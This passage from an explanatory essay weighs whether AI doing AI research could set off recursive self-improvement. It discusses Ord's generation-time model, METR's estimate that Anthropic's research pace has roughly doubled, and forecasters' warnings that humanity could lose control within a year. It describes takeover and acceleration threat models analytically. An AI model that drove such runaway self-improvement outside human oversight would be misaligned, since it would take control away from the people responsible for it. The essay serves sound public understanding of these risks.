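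The ceiling is also doubtful. The data end in 2023, when the current wave had reached about 42 percent of its estimated ceiling, so they don't cover the half of the curve that Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb requires. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to academic, industrial and joint projects. The three ceilings for the current wave add up to about 1,190 systems, while the fit to the total gives 1,665. Some systems may belong to none of the three groups, but the gap is large.

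The forecast has hardly been tested so far. In mid-2026, the number of new systems per year on the fitted curve would be only about 5 percent below its peak, and by 2030 it would be about a third below. Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers, so their curve doesn't measure capability directly. Companies could release fewer famous models and still make faster progress, or publish more papers and make less progress. As a forecast of capability, the curve already has a problem, since neither METR's horizons nor Epoch AI's index has slowed since 2024.

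### When AI does AI research

Curve fitting can't settle the question, but AI progress, unlike smartphone adoption, has a proposed cause of further acceleration. If AI models do the research that improves AI, they could set off the recursive self-improvement that Good described in 1965.

Ord sets out how economists have recently modelled it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of AI labour is C × A. Progress then follows

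dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and allows for ideas that get harder to find, as Bloom and his colleagues found with computer chips.

If C stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic only when λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, for example, the power of A is 1.2, so growth is hyperbolic. If β is 0.7 instead, the power is 0.8, and efficiency grows with the fifth power of time, which is fast at first but has a doubling time that keeps getting longer. AI could therefore do all the research on AI without causing an explosion, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

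Ord thinks such equations make a mathematical singularity look too easy to reach, because they treat the feedback as continuous, whereas real feedback comes in rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … does not.

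Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by a huge and growing factor. Increasing the exponent slightly, so that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, lets infinitely many rounds fit into about a century. Capability then becomes infinite even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

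If each round of AI improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability can keep doubling without becoming infinite at a fixed date. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later round is 30 percent shorter than the one before. Capability would become infinite after 40 months. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds are the same, so nobody could tell the two cases apart for the first two and a half years. After 40 months, capability has doubled seven times, to 128 times its starting level, and it continues to double every three months.

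Ord expects some such limit because the loops in AI research run at very different speeds. A model can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better methods of training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the slow parts stay the same. He thinks growth in the most likely explosion would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the loops, settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off.

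The process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

He also warns against looking for a singularity in METR's chart. A model's time horizon could become infinite if it performed the benchmark's kind of task perfectly at any length, but that model might still be unable to learn on the job or do anything very original.

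### How much AI already speeds up AI

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The share can't double twice more without passing 100 percent, so its growth has to slow, as the growth of smartphone ownership did. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

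Estimates of that speed-up changed within three months. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

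METR did this review as part of a larger study, in which its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They mainly used the company's own version of Epoch AI's index and compared growth before and since October 2025. The table combines their results with an earlier figure from Anthropic. The estimates come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

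| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's figure, including those models | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's figure under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If the pace has doubled, their guess implies that it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without help from AI. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

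Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders have to trust METR on one of the most important measurements in this debate.

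The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from informal polls, in which Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the company's overall gain may be modest. If AI made 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the overall pace to only 2.2 times the original. An explosion would require AI to take over more and more of the remaining work.

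Research could double its pace and then continue at that speed, so a doubling doesn't show that the feedback loop sustains itself. Cunningham and his co-authors estimated in September 2026 that the feedback was strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Generation times would be useful evidence, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report them. The Indian Express mentions three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These intervals are very short, but they aren't necessarily generation times, since a company can train several models in parallel and the later ones may build little on the earlier ones.

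### Whether the turning point is near

Some forecasters took METR's assessment as a reason to expect an explosion soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He stresses that METR found no important bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. According to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told followers he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

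Their best argument is that no bottleneck has appeared, because diminishing returns should otherwise have slowed the loop. But METR's staff changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind it. It is also much riskier to extrapolate from a single rise in pace over about a year than from a trend that has lasted for decades.

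In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on tidy benchmarks. He writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, gives some of the figures. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them.

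These figures support Naam's view of how capable AI is. METR's chart showed leading models completing half of all 12-hour tasks by February, but OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the shorter tasks in October.

These results give a more mixed picture of growth. Fitting METR's type of curve to them, and treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, puts the 50 percent horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, not far behind METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points for each month, but it helps to explain the disagreement. Naam emphasises the 80 percent horizon, which matters most to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. People who expect an explosion can reply that research tolerates many failures,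 as long as somebody can recognise the successes with little effort. METR's tests of judgement suggest that AI can't yet recognise them reliably in open-ended work.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less of it. The evidence for a doubled pace comes almost entirely from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) doubts that fast progress in computing will spread to other sectors. In October he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he thinks anticipated most of today's claims. He wrote that people who work with computers experience unprecedented change, while progress elsewhere has become very slow. He could download shelves of books within minutes, but Kurzweil's printed book took six weeks to reach him, about as long as it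 would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time.

This is a good objection to treating computers as an indicator of all technology. It is weaker against recursive self-improvement, because software research can speed up without faster ships or roads. But self-improving AI would still need chips and electricity, and AI can't yet build a chip factory or a power station faster than people can.
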